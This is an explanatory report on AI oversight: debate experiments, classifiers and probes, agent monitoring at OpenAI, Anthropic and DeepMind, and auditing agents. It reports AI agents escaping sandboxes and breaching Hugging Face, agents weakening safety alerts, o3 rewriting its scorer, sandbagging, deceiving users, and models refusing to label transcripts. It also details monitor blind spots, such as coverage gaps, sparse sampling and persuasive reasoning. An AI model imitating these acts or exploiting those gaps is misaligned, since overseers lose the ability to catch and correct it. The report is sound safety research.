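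Early experiments with one or two turns of debate did not significantly improve judges' accuracy. The first strong result with AI debaters came from Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. The debaters could read a science-fiction story that the judges could not. A program marked which of the debaters' quotations appeared in the story. The researchers compared debate with consultancy, in which a single model argues for an answer while the judge asks it questions. They made the consultant defend the wrong answer half the time.

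| | Human judges | AI judges |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 60% | 48% |
| Consultancy | 78% | 54% |
| Debate | 88% | 76% |

Khan and colleagues also made the models more persuasive by generating many arguments and keeping the one most likely to persuade a judge. In tests with AI judges, this made the judges more accurate in debates and less accurate in consultancies. In debates, it helped the debater with the right answer more than the one with the wrong answer, but a consultant had no opponent to expose a persuasive false argument.

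Since the judges couldn't see the story, debate may have helped mainly by supplying quotations. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) tested this with AI judges on nine tasks, using 128 questions from each. Debate beat consultancy on all nine. When the debaters had an article that the judge couldn't see, the judge did better with debate than alone, but no better than when given the article. When the judge had everything the debaters had, as in the mathematics and logic questions, debate had little or no advantage over the judge answering alone.

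Consultancy is also a weak baseline for debate, because real AI systems don't argue for the wrong answer half the time. When Kenton and colleagues let the consultant choose its own answer, judges were equally convinced by its right and wrong choices. When a debater chose its answer and faced an opponent, judges were much better at rejecting its wrong choices, though slightly worse at accepting its right ones.

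### Where debate stands in 2026

Elasky and colleagues studied when debate helps an AI judge that can see the whole problem. One model proposed a solution to a programming problem or a visual puzzle, a critic agreed or disagreed with it, and a weaker model judged whether it was correct. For comparison, the first model also argued for its solution without a critic.

In three of five pairings of models, the critic improved the judge's score by about 14 to 16 percentage points, on a measure that gives equal weight to correct and incorrect solutions. In the other two, it made no detectable difference. The critic helped when it was better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions and the judge checked the critique. For example, a critic might name an input that makes a program fail, and the judge can work through that input. In the two unsuccessful pairings, the critic was no better at this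 than the judge, and the judge checked less once it had a critic's opinion to summarise.

Elasky and colleagues acknowledge that five pairings are too few to establish a rule. They also found that further rounds of argument made no measurable difference. Most of the benefit came from one independent critique, so these results support critics at least as much as debate.

The newest evidence on human judges comes from *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), which reports five experiments with 507 people on little-known scientific and technological developments. The researchers led about half the participants to start with a false belief about the topic. Reading a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. With a single consultant, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change that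 could easily be chance.

The improvement is encouraging because nobody had hidden a document from the judges. But the debate group started ten points lower than the consultancy group, so it had more room to improve, and it ended only about eight points above random guessing. With roughly 100 people in each group, the final nine-point gap between them could also be due to chance. Combining the judges' votes helped more. When Carro and colleagues grouped people who had read the same kind of debate and weighted their votes by confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. In a separate experiment, letting people discuss the debate afterwards didn't improve their answers.

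Debate had mixed effects on AI judges weaker than the debaters. It raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that may be chance, and that of Gemma, a small open model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. A debate that helps people can therefore mislead an AI judge used in their place.

### Debate as a training method

Irving, Christiano and Amodei intended debate mainly as a way to train models. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) tested this at Google DeepMind in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. They trained a Gemini model to solve hard mathematics problems, with a weaker Gemini model as judge. In ordinary training, where the judge saw only the solution, the model soon began reward hacking, and its rewards rose while its accuracy fell.

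In the debate version, the same model also learned to play a critic, which earned more when the judge rejected the solution. The judge stayed reliable for much longer. Accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% in ordinary training and 77.3% when the rewards came from an answer key. Debate therefore closed a little under half of the gap between an AI judge and perfect marking:

(74.7 − 72.6) / (77.3 − 72.6) = 2.1 / 4.7 = 45%

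The difference in peak accuracy is small. It matters more that accuracy stayed near its peak, because developers without an answer key can't tell when accuracy has started to fall, so they wouldn't know when to stop training.

The result depended on limiting the critic to 150 words. In early runs without a limit, the critic wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every time, because the judge favoured long arguments. Kenton and colleagues think this probably happens by default in debate training. The limit prevented it but also kept the critic from explaining complicated errors.

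Some researchers want to replace the contest between models with collaboration. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) has the models work together to reduce their disagreement to simpler points that a weak judge can check.

Even a successful debate method would be only part of an argument that a system is safe. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau, Hilton and Irving (2025) list four things a developer would have to show about an AI that does research inside the company: it has become good at debate, being good at debate means it is mostly honest, it will stay honest once in use, and its work can tolerate some errors. Experiments so far have mostly addressed whether debate rewards honesty, using questions with known answers.

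### Research that confirms a wrong answer

Perhaps people don't need an opposing debater if they have time to investigate the AI's answer themselves. Recchia and colleagues tested this in an experiment in which 106 freelancers each answered 48 two-option questions about contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. For each question, participants estimated how likely each option was, read GPT-4's answer, and then spent about 20 minutes researching it online. They knew that GPT-4 was usually but not always right. Half the participants also received six questions from GPT-4 suggesting what to look into.

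Participants with suggestions were right 73% of the time and those without them 74%, a difference that could be due to chance. GPT-4 was right 75% of the time, so someone who accepted all of its answers without doing any research would have done at least as well as the average participant did after about 16 hours of research.

The suggestions may have failed to help partly because they were poor. When GPT-4 was wrong, experts judged that only 39% of its suggested questions would lead a non-expert in a useful direction. Participants' confidence in wrong answers often rose because they looked for something that contradicted GPT-4 and found nothing. One wrote, "I had no choice but to lean towards the answer AI provided".

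Recchia and colleagues call this confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour information that supports what one already believes. Some increase in confidence would be reasonable, since failing to find a problem is weak evidence that there isn't one. The participants' research also had some value, because it raised their confidence less when GPT-4's answers were wrong. But both groups saw GPT-4's answer before they started, so the experiment can't show whether they would have researched better without it.

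An earlier experiment by the same team tested more directly whether people do better than they would by simply accepting the model's answers. The model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, was right 75% of the time. People who chatted with it before answering were right 69% of the time, which was significantly less often. People who also read its arguments for both options were right 73% of the time, which wasn't significantly different from the model alone. DeepMind's fact-checking study likewise found that a pair of opposing arguments neither helped nor misled people.

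Recchia and colleagues stress that they tested simple methods on two-option questions, with judges who weren't experts. They did not test debates with several turns, and they write that little can be concluded from their results about the prospects of scalable oversight in general. They recommend comparing any new method with deferring to the AI. They knew of no published test in which human judges using an oversight method did better than people who simply consulted a leading model that chose its own answer. The experiment by Carro and colleagues is not such a test, because its consultants had to argue for assigned answers.

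### When advice informs and when it only persuades

If a judge is just as likely to accept a wrong answer as a right one after hearing the argument for it, the argument has persuaded the judge without informing them. This happened to the AI judges in 2024 when a consultant chose which answer to argue for.

Advice has mostly helped judges when it pointed to something they could check for themselves, such as a passage in a story or an input that breaks a program. CriticGPT's reviewers, for example, could run the code. The freelancers could search the internet, but 20 minutes isn't long enough to learn the contract law needed to see why a plausible answer is wrong.

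Being able to check claims doesn't help a judge who never checks them, as happened in Elasky and colleagues' two unsuccessful pairings. People who do check can make mistakes, so *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) treats the quality of a check and the person's skill in carrying it out as separate sources of error. If a check lets through 10% of false claims when done properly, and the person does it wrongly 10% of the time, up to 19% of false claims could get through.

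An adviser can also mislead a judge by leaving things out. The same paper recounts an earlier finding that many human judges went wrong in consultancies because the consultant had obscured the relevant evidence. Even if every quotation from the will is accurate, the judge will choose the wrong heir if nobody mentions the amendment, and an opponent has a reason to mention it.

The pharmacy chain could measure the difference by giving its pharmacists a mix of true and deliberately false critiques of its chatbot's answers. If they accept 90% of the true ones and 20% of the false ones, the critiques are informing them. If they accept 90% and 85%, they are mostly taking the critic's word. The chain would have to test hard questions separately, because a pharmacist who can look up a dose in the leaflet may have no way to check a claim about a rare genetic disorder.

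## How do AI filters and monitors moderate other AI systems in use?

AI filters block individual messages that break a written policy, while AI monitors read what an agent has done and alert someone if it looks wrong. Both work on live traffic, usually with no person watching. Anthropic's latest published filter blocks about one request in 2,000, by the company's own figures, and adds little to the cost of running a model. Monitors catch most misbehaviour in tests, but misbehaviour is rare in ordinary use, so most of a single monitor's alerts there are likely to be false. Outside reviewers have also found that some agent activity at OpenAI and Anthropic went unmonitored.

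### How a filter learns a policy

An airline that wants to stop its chatbot from promising refunds could start by writing a policy on what the chatbot may say. The chatbot may explain the published refund rules, but it may not tell a particular customer that their refund is on its way. Staff can't think of every way the subject might come up, so they give the policy to a language model, which writes thousands of conversations, some that follow the policy and some that break it. These include conversations in Spanish, conversations full of typos, and conversations in which the customer claims to be the airline's chief executive. Developers use these examples to train a classifier, a program that sorts text into categories, to score how likely each new message is to break the policy.

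The airline also has to pick a threshold, the score at which the filter blocks a message. Suppose it tests the filter on 100 forbidden promises and 10,000 harmless replies. A low threshold blocks 96 of the promises and 100 of the harmless replies, while a high one blocks 85 promises and 10 harmless replies. If each promise that gets through costs the airline $400, and each wrongly blocked reply costs it $5 in goodwill, the low threshold saves $4,400 more on promises than the high one but loses $450 more on replies. But real traffic may contain only one forbidden promise for every 10,000 harmless replies. The low threshold would then save only $44 more on average and still lose $450 more, so the airline should choose the high one.

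Anthropic built its filter this way, from a written policy it calls a constitution. The filter is mainly meant to stop universal jailbreaks, which are ways of wording requests that get a model to answer a whole range of forbidden questions. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that the filter raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or 19 conversations, in a random sample of 5,000 conversations from Claude's website. The filter also added 23.7% to the computing cost of running the model, even though building it from a smaller version of Claude had already saved money.

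A year later, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) described a cheaper version with two stages. The first stage is a linear probe, which reads the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing text. The probe multiplies each activation (a) by a weight (w) learned from examples, and adds up the results with a constant (b):

score = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + b

The probe reads activations that the model computes anyway, so it adds very little computation and can check every exchange as the model writes. Suspicious exchanges go to the second stage, a classifier that Anthropic made by further training Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller models. Most of the saving in computation comes from running the second stage rarely. If it added 25% to the computation for an exchange but ran on only 4% of exchanges, it would add 1% on average.

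The new system refused 0.05% of requests in real use. Its computing overhead was 3.5% of the last-generation system's overhead. If the last-generation system added 23.7% to the compute needed to run the model, as the 2025 version did, the new one would add about 0.8%.

A refusal rate differs from a false-alarm rate because some of the refused requests presumably should have been refused. As for misses, testers found no universal jailbreak that answered all eight target questions in even half the detail an unprotected model would give. That is a good result against an attacker who wants a full set of instructions, but one who needs only a single answer would find it easier to succeed.

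Google DeepMind has deployed probes too, and *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of January 2026* compares them with Anthropic's. A language model processes text in a series of layers. Anthropic's probes read all the layers and assess the request and the answer together, while DeepMind's read one middle layer and assess only the request. DeepMind also chose a harder subject, cyberattacks, where known jailbreaks still succeeded more than 1% of the time against every method it tried.

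Both systems guard against people who misuse a model. They don't address a model that misbehaves on its own, or one that has learned in training to keep its activations from triggering the probe.

### OpenAI's four layers

An agent can do harm through a series of steps that each look ordinary. Opening a customer database, compressing a file and sending an email are all normal office tasks, but together they could be theft. A monitor therefore needs to read much more of the record than a filter does.

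In early 2026, OpenAI used an AI monitor to review records of its internal coding agents' work after they had finished. *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (Tarre, 2026) describes how the monitor, built with GPT-5.4 Thinking, examined the agents' reasoning and tool use and sent suspicious cases to people. According to *OpenAI Deploys GPT-5.4 to Monitor AI Agents for Misalignment Risks* (Blockchain News, 2026), the monitor analysed tens of millions of coding runs in five months. About 1,000 runs triggered alerts that required human review, many of them from OpenAI's own tests of the system. No alert reached the highest level of severity.

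Those numbers are reassuring only if the monitor caught most of what went wrong, and OpenAI said it could not yet confidently measure how much the monitor missed. The monitor also wasn't running everywhere. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of internal cybersecurity evaluations and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI has acknowledged that its misalignment monitors were not active during those evaluations, according to Diario TI, a Spanish-language technology news site.

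On 29 October 2026, OpenAI described a larger system with four automated layers and a person at the end. The later layers read less than the early ones and cost more to run. NDTV Profit and Diario TI give the details. Such a system might have to assess, for example, an agent that was assigned to speed up a payroll program but starts reading a folder of passwords.

Activation probes, similar in principle to the one in Anthropic's filter, flag the agent's activity. A reviewer model then reads the recent conversation and the agent's chain of thought and tool use, with the same context the agent had when it acted. The reviewer looks for deception, unauthorised actions and attempts to manipulate an evaluation.

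If the behaviour still looks suspicious after review, an investigating agent takes over. It can read the payroll agent's entire history and run code in an isolated environment to check the evidence. It might discover that the user told the agent an hour earlier to fetch a password from that folder. OpenAI uses one kind of investigator for security incidents that may need intervention and another for behaviour worth studying but not urgent.

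For sensitive work, the next layer compares the agent's record with network logs and other evidence from outside the conversation. This can reveal a connection the agent never mentioned. The security investigator then decides whether to alert a person. High-priority alerts usually reach OpenAI's security and training teams within 15 minutes, and some critical ones pause the agent's work automatically.

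Most layers receive only what the previous one passed on, so a bad run that the probes miss might never be found. To catch some of these, OpenAI also sends the reviewer a random 5% of the activity that the probes did not flag. If the reviewer recognised every bad run it was sent and found three in that 5%, the probes would have missed about 60 in total, leaving about 57 undiscovered. Training runs of OpenAI's most advanced models and internal traffic from Codex, the company's coding agent, go straight to the reviewer.

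For models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI monitors every reinforcement learning run, every evaluation and every environment in which the model has tools. It also monitors all internal Codex traffic and most other work by models it considers more capable than GPT-5.5 Thinking.

Customers get a reduced version of the monitor. It checks tool use by models above OpenAI's critical cybersecurity threshold, but it doesn't cover every way of connecting to them, and OpenAI's privacy commitments can limit how much context it receives. It can pause a conversation and warn the user or a company's security team, but it doesn't routinely send cases to OpenAI's staff. The person who receives the warning may therefore know the business well but have little experience with misbehaving agents.

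### A replay and a real escape

OpenAI tested the new monitors by replaying the recorded activity from the July incident. The monitors alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents first escaped their sandbox, the isolated environment meant to contain them. That was more than 30 hours before the agents breached Hugging Face's systems.

This is OpenAI's own reconstruction, and Diario TI notes that nobody has published an independent validation. OpenAI also strengthened its monitors after the incident, when it already knew what the agents had done. Catching the same agents again is therefore to be expected, and is little evidence of how the monitors would handle a new kind of attack.

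The replay also doesn't show how people would have responded to the alert. Diario TI reports that false alarms prevent OpenAI from sending urgent alerts around the clock for all its work. Only alerts from training runs of its most advanced models can wake someone at any hour. Alerts from other work go out during working hours, and alerts for internal Codex traffic are switched off.

The July incident began in an evaluation, not a training run. Under these rules, an alert at six on a Friday evening could wait 63 hours, until nine on Monday morning, which is about twice the warning time estimated from the replay. OpenAI is also working on a safeguard that would pause an agent's activity if nobody dismisses a critical alert within 30 minutes. This would solve the problem if it applied to the Friday alert.

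A real case from September is better evidence. During training, a model got onto the internet from a supposedly isolated environment. Monitors flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, Business Today reports. OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning for its most advanced models while it strengthened their containment. But this happened in the one kind of work where alerts can reach people at night, and one success isn't enough to establish a detection rate.

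### What outsiders found at OpenAI

The most detailed outside check covered the older system. In *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*, Rein and Kaufman (2026) report on three weeks inside the company, from 21 July to 11 August. Rein works at METR and Kaufman at Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit. They could read OpenAI's code, internal documents and the monitors' instructions, and interviewed about a dozen researchers and engineers. They focused on how much of the agents' activity OpenAI monitored and whether an agent could in principle disable or get around the monitors.

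*Red Team Finds Gaps in OpenAI’s Agent Monitoring* (Cross, 2026) reports an estimate that about 75% to 94% of one large category of internal agent traffic was eligible for monitoring, with substantial uncertainty in both directions. The category was traffic from models at least as strong as GPT-5.5 through the Responses API, which programs use to call OpenAI's models. For internal Codex traffic, the figure was 99.2%.

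However, Diario TI reports that about 10% of the Codex traffic that OpenAI should have monitored between May and July may have gone unreviewed. If so, the reviewed share was closer to 89% than 99%.

The harm from a gap in monitoring depends on why an agent misbehaves. If agents make honest mistakes equally often everywhere, monitoring 94% of their activity gives the monitor a chance to catch 94% of the mistakes. An agent trying to avoid detection could do everything harmful in the other 6%. Rein and Kaufman found several weaknesses that an agent could have used to escape monitoring. According to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Flags AI Misalignment As Agents Turned Off Safety Alerts* (2026), agents have weakened OpenAI's monitoring during internal work, and the company does not yet have a satisfying explanation.

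It is unclear how many of the weaknesses remain. CNA's *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI's internal monitoring system* reported on 22 October that OpenAI had fixed all those affecting its production safeguards, though METR had not checked the fixes. METR amended its account a week later, and Diario TI reports that OpenAI now says most of them are fixed and one fix is still in progress.

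The public also knows only part of what the reviewers found. OpenAI received a 61-page report, but METR and Redwood agreed to publish only a broad summary and let OpenAI remove sensitive information from it. According to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*, the reviewers could not independently disclose what the company removed, although they expect future reviews to be more open. They also did not test the system that OpenAI described on 29 October, so that system's coverage figures come only from OpenAI.

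### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Anthropic relies more on reviewing records after the fact. Diario TI (2026) compares the three companies and describes Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, which covers the period up to 15 July. Automated monitors read transcripts of the company's internal use of Claude, and a separate monitor searches training data for reward hacking. The models that read the transcripts are weaker than the ones they monitor. Anthropic says that most high-risk internal use is visible to its monitors, but gives no percentages.

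For part of its traffic, Anthropic's monitors read only a 0.2% sample, or one transcript in 500. If 100 runs in that traffic went wrong, there would be only an 18% chance that the sample included even one of them:

1 − 0.998¹⁰⁰ = 18%

It would take about 1,500 bad runs to raise the chance to 95%. The traffic included cybersecurity evaluations in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems.

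METR has reviewed Anthropic's monitoring twice. In March, Rein spent three weeks testing part of it. He found ways to avoid the monitors and showed that very basic attempts at manipulation fooled them. He also found a bug that had left some agents' work unreviewed, which Anthropic fixed within 24 hours. In October, METR reviewed the August report and agreed that the risk was low, but attributed this mainly to the models' limited abilities, not to the safeguards. METR also pointed out that human review ran days behind.

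Anthropic took much longer to discover one case, in which a Claude model sent a false report to the Philadelphia police on 18 July. The company discovered it on 28 September, 72 days later. By then it was too late for monitoring to prevent the mistake, though it could still help the company understand it.

Google DeepMind published its plans for monitoring AI agents in June. It treats agents like employees who may be disloyal and borrows from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods. It proposes judging a monitoring system by how much activity it covers, how well it detects problems, and how quickly someone responds. A prototype has reviewed about a million completed tasks by coding agents, and DeepMind used it as the basis for a live monitor of an agent called Gemini Spark. An executive told *Fortune* that part of the plan was already in use, but the company has not said which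 part.

DeepMind's three measures are a good way to compare the companies, because a system can do well on two and still fail on the third. If a system covers 90% of bad runs, detects 90% of those, and gets a timely response to 80% of the ones it detects, it will stop about 65% of all bad runs.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | All training by reinforcement learning, evaluations and tool use for models at GPT-6 Astra's level or above | Most high-risk internal use, by its own account, with some traffic sampled at 0.2% | About a million coding tasks in a prototype, and one agent live |
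| Detection rate in real use | No figure | No figure | No figure |
| Human response | Usually within 15 minutes for top alerts, but at all hours only for the most advanced training | Days late, according to METR | No figure |
| Published outside review | METR and Redwood, on the system before its expansion | METR, in March and October | None that Diario TI could find |

OpenAI said that monitors built on GPT-5.6 Sol caught significantly more cases than monitors built on two related models, Terra and Luna. Part of the difference arose because OpenAI had written the monitoring instructions to suit Sol. It did not publish the detection rates.

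These companies also use protections other than monitoring. After their incidents, Anthropic cut off live internet access in all its internal evaluations, and OpenAI announced that it would isolate the training of its most advanced models from the internet. An agent without a connection cannot break into an outside company, even if a monitor misses the attempt.

### Reading an agent's reasoning

All three companies depend heavily on reading the chain of thought, where a model can be very candid about what it is doing. *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) describes one of METR's tests, in which OpenAI's o3 model had to write a program that solved contest problems. Instead, o3 changed the function that scored its work so that every answer would pass. In its chain of thought, it explained exactly why the official scorer would be fooled.

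If training lowers a model's reward whenever its reasoning reveals cheating, the model may learn to cheat without writing about it, and developers could lose this source of evidence. OpenAI has observed this, so it keeps training examples that set off a monitor and leaves their rewards unchanged. The drawback is that a model that cheats successfully still earns its reward. OpenAI also says that advanced models, including GPT-6 Astra, have gained more control over what their reasoning reveals.

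Reasoning that looks candid can also mislead a monitor. METR examined an incident involving Anthropic's model Mythos 5 and found that the monitor flagged about 1% of the model's actions when given its chain of thought, and about 50% without it. According to Diario TI, the reasoning may have justified the actions well enough to persuade the monitor. In DeepMind's fact-checking study, an AI's reasoning similarly made people worse at spotting its errors.

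This is one incident, and in o3's case the reasoning revealed the cheating. A developer could have one monitor read the reasoning and another read only the actions, then investigate if either raised an alarm. That would cost more and produce more false alarms, but a persuasive excuse in the reasoning would no longer be enough to hide an action.

### Accuracy on labelled transcripts

Outsiders can measure detection rates on MALT (Manually-reviewed Agentic Labeled Transcripts), a public set of transcripts of leading models working on METR's software and research tasks. Human reviewers labelled some of the transcripts for misbehaviour. METR tested whether AI models could find the same cases and released results in October 2025.

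In October 2026, Hall and Thompson reran the test with two of the original models (GPT-5 and GPT-5 nano) and three newer ones (GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.8 Flash). With the false-alarm rate set at 5%, the strongest models caught nearly all the reward hacking and about 80% of the sandbagging, in which a model hides how capable it is. Every model caught o3's altered scoring function.

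Hall and Thompson had also hoped to test Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5, but both refused to label the transcripts. They suspect the models would have complied with different instructions, but they kept METR's wording so that the results would be comparable. A company that upgrades its monitor could likewise find that the new model refuses to do the job.

The sandbagging result may not apply to real cases. Researchers typically produced those transcripts by telling a model to sabotage its task and then editing the instruction out of its reasoning. A model that sandbags without being told to might leave different traces. The human labels may also contain mistakes.

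A 5% false-alarm rate would be far too high for a system like OpenAI's, because it would produce about half a million alerts on ten million runs. OpenAI's monitor of early 2026 sent people about 1,000 alerts from tens of millions of runs, so its false-alarm rate for those alerts was at most 0.01%, which is at least 500 times lower. A stricter threshold also catches fewer real cases, and the results at 5% don't show how many fewer.

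Hall and Thompson conclude that these models are not good enough when catching nearly every case is very important, but are extremely useful for estimating how common misbehaviour is. Both tasks are harder when misbehaviour is rare.

### Why most alerts are false

Suppose agents complete 100,000 runs, of which 1,000 (1%) are bad and 99,000 are harmless. The monitor flags 98% of the bad runs and 5% of the harmless ones.

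True alerts: 1,000 × 0.98 = 980

False alerts: 99,000 × 0.05 = 4,950

Share of alerts that are real: 980 / 5,930 = 17%

The monitor misses only 20 bad runs, but about five in six of its alerts are false. Suppose a second reviewer examines all 5,930 alerts and keeps 90% of the true ones and 10% of the false ones.

True alerts kept: 980 × 0.9 = 882

False alerts kept: 4,950 × 0.1 = 495

Share of alerts that are real: 882 / 1,377 = 64%

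This is a good reason to build monitoring in layers, but each layer also misses some bad runs. The two reviewers together miss 118 bad runs instead of 20. A third reviewer with the same error rates would raise the share of alerts that are real to 94% and the number of missed bad runs to 206.

The calculation assumes that the second reviewer is as accurate on the cases that fooled the first as it is on others. It may not be, since AI models tend to make the same mistakes. If half the false alerts that fooled the first reviewer also fool the second, 2,475 will remain instead of 495, and only 26% of the remaining alerts will be real. Evidence from a different source should help. For example, a network log can show that an agent never sent the suspicious file, even if the transcript suggests it did.

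The result also depends heavily on the base rate. If only ten of the 100,000 runs were bad, the first monitor would raise about 5,000 false alerts and ten true ones. Even after the independent second reviewer checked them, only about one in 58 of the remaining alerts would be real. Sabotage by a capable model might be even rarer than ten runs in 100,000.

Estimating how common misbehaviour is doesn't require knowing which alerts are real. The correction formula for AI judges works for monitors too. In the original example, the monitor flagged 5.93% of runs, so the estimated share of bad runs is:

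(0.0593 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.98 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.0093 / 0.93 = 1%

But the estimate depends on accurate error rates. If the true false-alarm rate were 4%, the monitor would flag 4.94% of runs, and an analyst who still believed it was 5% would estimate a rate of misbehaviour slightly below zero. The method is therefore better suited to common misbehaviour, such as reward hacking in training, than to misbehaviour as rare as 1% of runs, unless the analyst knows the false-alarm rate very precisely.

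### Who reads the alerts?

If a person takes 20 minutes to check each of the 1,377 remaining alerts, checking them all takes 459 hours. A company whose agents complete 100,000 runs a day would need 57 people checking alerts for eight hours a day, or 247 without the second reviewer. OpenAI's restricted alert hours are consistent with its having run into this problem.

Reviewers also have to decide what counts as a real alert. DeepMind found that most of the events its prototype flagged showed misunderstandings or overeager agents, not hostile intent. A security team may still want to know about these events, because an overeager agent can do harm, such as deleting the wrong folder. But if the team sees hundreds of them for every case of deliberate deception, it may start closing every alert quickly.

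Careful readers can also make mistakes, especially once they have seen an AI's answer, as in the study by Shi and colleagues. A responder at the end of OpenAI's system is in a similar position, because an AI investigator has already reviewed the evidence and decided it deserves attention. If the fact-checking results apply here, it might help for the responder to read the logs before the investigator's conclusion.

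People who read only alerts also can't tell how many bad runs never produced one. OpenAI's 5% random sample can reveal runs that the probes missed, but an AI model reads the sample, so a kind of misbehaviour that both the probes and that model overlook will stay hidden. OpenAI also audits current internal traffic and tests its monitors on simulated attacks.

A company could have people read a random selection of runs that raised no alert. In the two-reviewer example, 118 of those 98,623 runs are bad, so a person would have to read about 836, on average, to find one. At 20 minutes each, that would take 279 hours. It would be much quicker to plant 200 known bad runs in the traffic and count how many reach a person. At the error rates above, about 176 of them should reach one. But this only measures detection of the kinds of misbehaviour somebody thought to plant.

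## Can AI agents audit and investigate other AI systems?

AI agents can already do most of the routine work in an audit, but people still need to check their conclusions. When Anthropic tested its auditing procedure, its agent recorded clear evidence against three sabotaging models but left two of them out of its overall findings. A person who read the transcripts identified all three. Investigators face a similar problem after an incident, usually with far more to read. Outside researchers who examined the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents had to rely on AI analysts, which made mistakes and sometimes excused the agents they were investigating.

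### From a question to a report

Suppose the pharmacy chain wants to know whether its chatbot would talk a customer out of seeing a doctor in order to sell them something. Staff could pose as customers, but they would only have time for a few dozen conversations, while an AI auditor can hold hundreds.

Anthropic's *Petri* (2025) describes a free tool for this. A person first writes a seed instruction, a short description of what to test. The pharmacy might instruct the auditor to play a customer who has had a cough for two months, mentions losing weight, and asks for a syrup.

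An auditor model turns the seed into a scenario. It writes the chatbot's instructions, plays the customer, and invents the results when the chatbot looks something up, such as which syrups are in stock. If the chatbot gives a cautious answer, the auditor can rewind the conversation and try another approach. It can also write the first few words of the chatbot's reply and let the chatbot continue.

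Another model, the judge, then scores the transcript on 36 qualities, such as whether the chatbot deceived the user. The judge has to collect quotations from the transcript before summarising it, because Anthropic found that the judge invented fewer details this way. Finally, people sort the transcripts by score and read the most worrying ones.

Anthropic tried Petri on 14 models with 111 seeds. Five models took turns as auditor and as judge, partly because a judge may favour models from its own family. Each of the 14 models therefore took part in 555 conversations and received 2,775 scores. Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok-4 and Kimi K2 deceived users at rates that Anthropic called concerning. Some models also tried to report their employers for acts that the scenario described as harmless, such as dumping clean water into the ocean.

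The scores are useful for comparing models but of little use for judging one model by itself. If half the seeds tempt a chatbot to lie, its average deception score will probably be higher than if only a tenth of them do. The pharmacy could use Petri to compare this year's chatbot with last year's, but it couldn't set a sensible pass mark without reading transcripts.

People also have to supply most of the ideas. Anthropic found that models were good at producing variations on a seed but not particularly good at inventing scenarios. If nobody at the pharmacy thinks to ask about children's doses, the audit may well never cover them. Early versions of the auditor also asked leading questions or gave up after one refusal.

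### Finding flaws that researchers planted

An audit that finds nothing is hard to interpret, because the model may be fine or the auditor may be bad at finding flaws. Researchers therefore play auditing games, in which one team trains a flaw into a model and another team, which doesn't know what the flaw is, tries to find it.

In an early auditing game, three of four human teams discovered a model's hidden objective, which was to exploit errors in the system that scored its answers. People can play a game like this only once, because afterwards they know the hidden objective, but AI agents can restart from the same point as often as researchers like.

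Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, published in July 2025, describes three such agents. The first played the same game as the human teams and found the hidden objective in 13% of its runs. It tended to fixate on its early guesses. When Anthropic ran many copies and pooled their findings, the success rate rose to 42%.

Pooling helped less than one might expect. If ten runs each have an independent 13% chance of success, at least one will succeed about 75% of the time. So either the runs tended to fail for the same reasons, or the system had trouble recognising the right answer among the wrong ones. The measured success rates, with and without pooling, may also overstate the agent's ability, since Anthropic used this game to develop the agent as well as to test it.

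The second agent receives a description of a behaviour and builds a test for it. In 88% of runs, its test distinguished models that had the behaviour from models that didn't. The third agent holds hundreds of conversations, looking for anything concerning. It found seven of ten planted behaviours, but a person had to review the many transcripts it produced. The tasks differ, so the results aren't directly comparable, but they suggest that agents are better at testing for a known problem than at working out what the problem is.

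*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) is a larger test that uses 56 models, each built with one of 14 hidden behaviours. For example, some subtly favoured Russia's interests in policy discussions, and some gave only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers. The models were also trained to be less likely to confess. An investigator agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned each model, then made ten guesses about its behaviour, and succeeded if any of them was right.

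| What the investigator could use | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus Petri's transcripts and summaries | 30.9% |
| Chat, plus a tool that has the model continue many pieces of raw text | 58.0% |

The 58% comes mostly from the easier models, which had learned their behaviour by reading documents about it. The hardest models had learned from example conversations, and their later training penalised confessions. The investigator succeeded on those models 22.2% of the time on average, and no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. Nobody knows which group a future model with a real hidden aim would resemble, so the 58% could greatly overstate how often an investigator would succeed.

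Giving the investigator more evidence made it worse. Sheshadri and colleagues found that investigators who read Petri's summaries questioned the model only about a third as often as those who didn't, and half of them used their questions to test suspicions taken from Petri. This helped them catch models that agreed with users' mistakes, raising the number of successful runs from 17 to 41 out of 64. But for models that withheld information from users who might harm animals, the number of successful runs fell from 60 to 37. People who see an AI's verdict can make a similar mistake.

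Investigators also misread good evidence. Petri's summaries described one model becoming increasingly peppy as a conversation went on, but the investigators mistook this for flattery and missed the behaviour.

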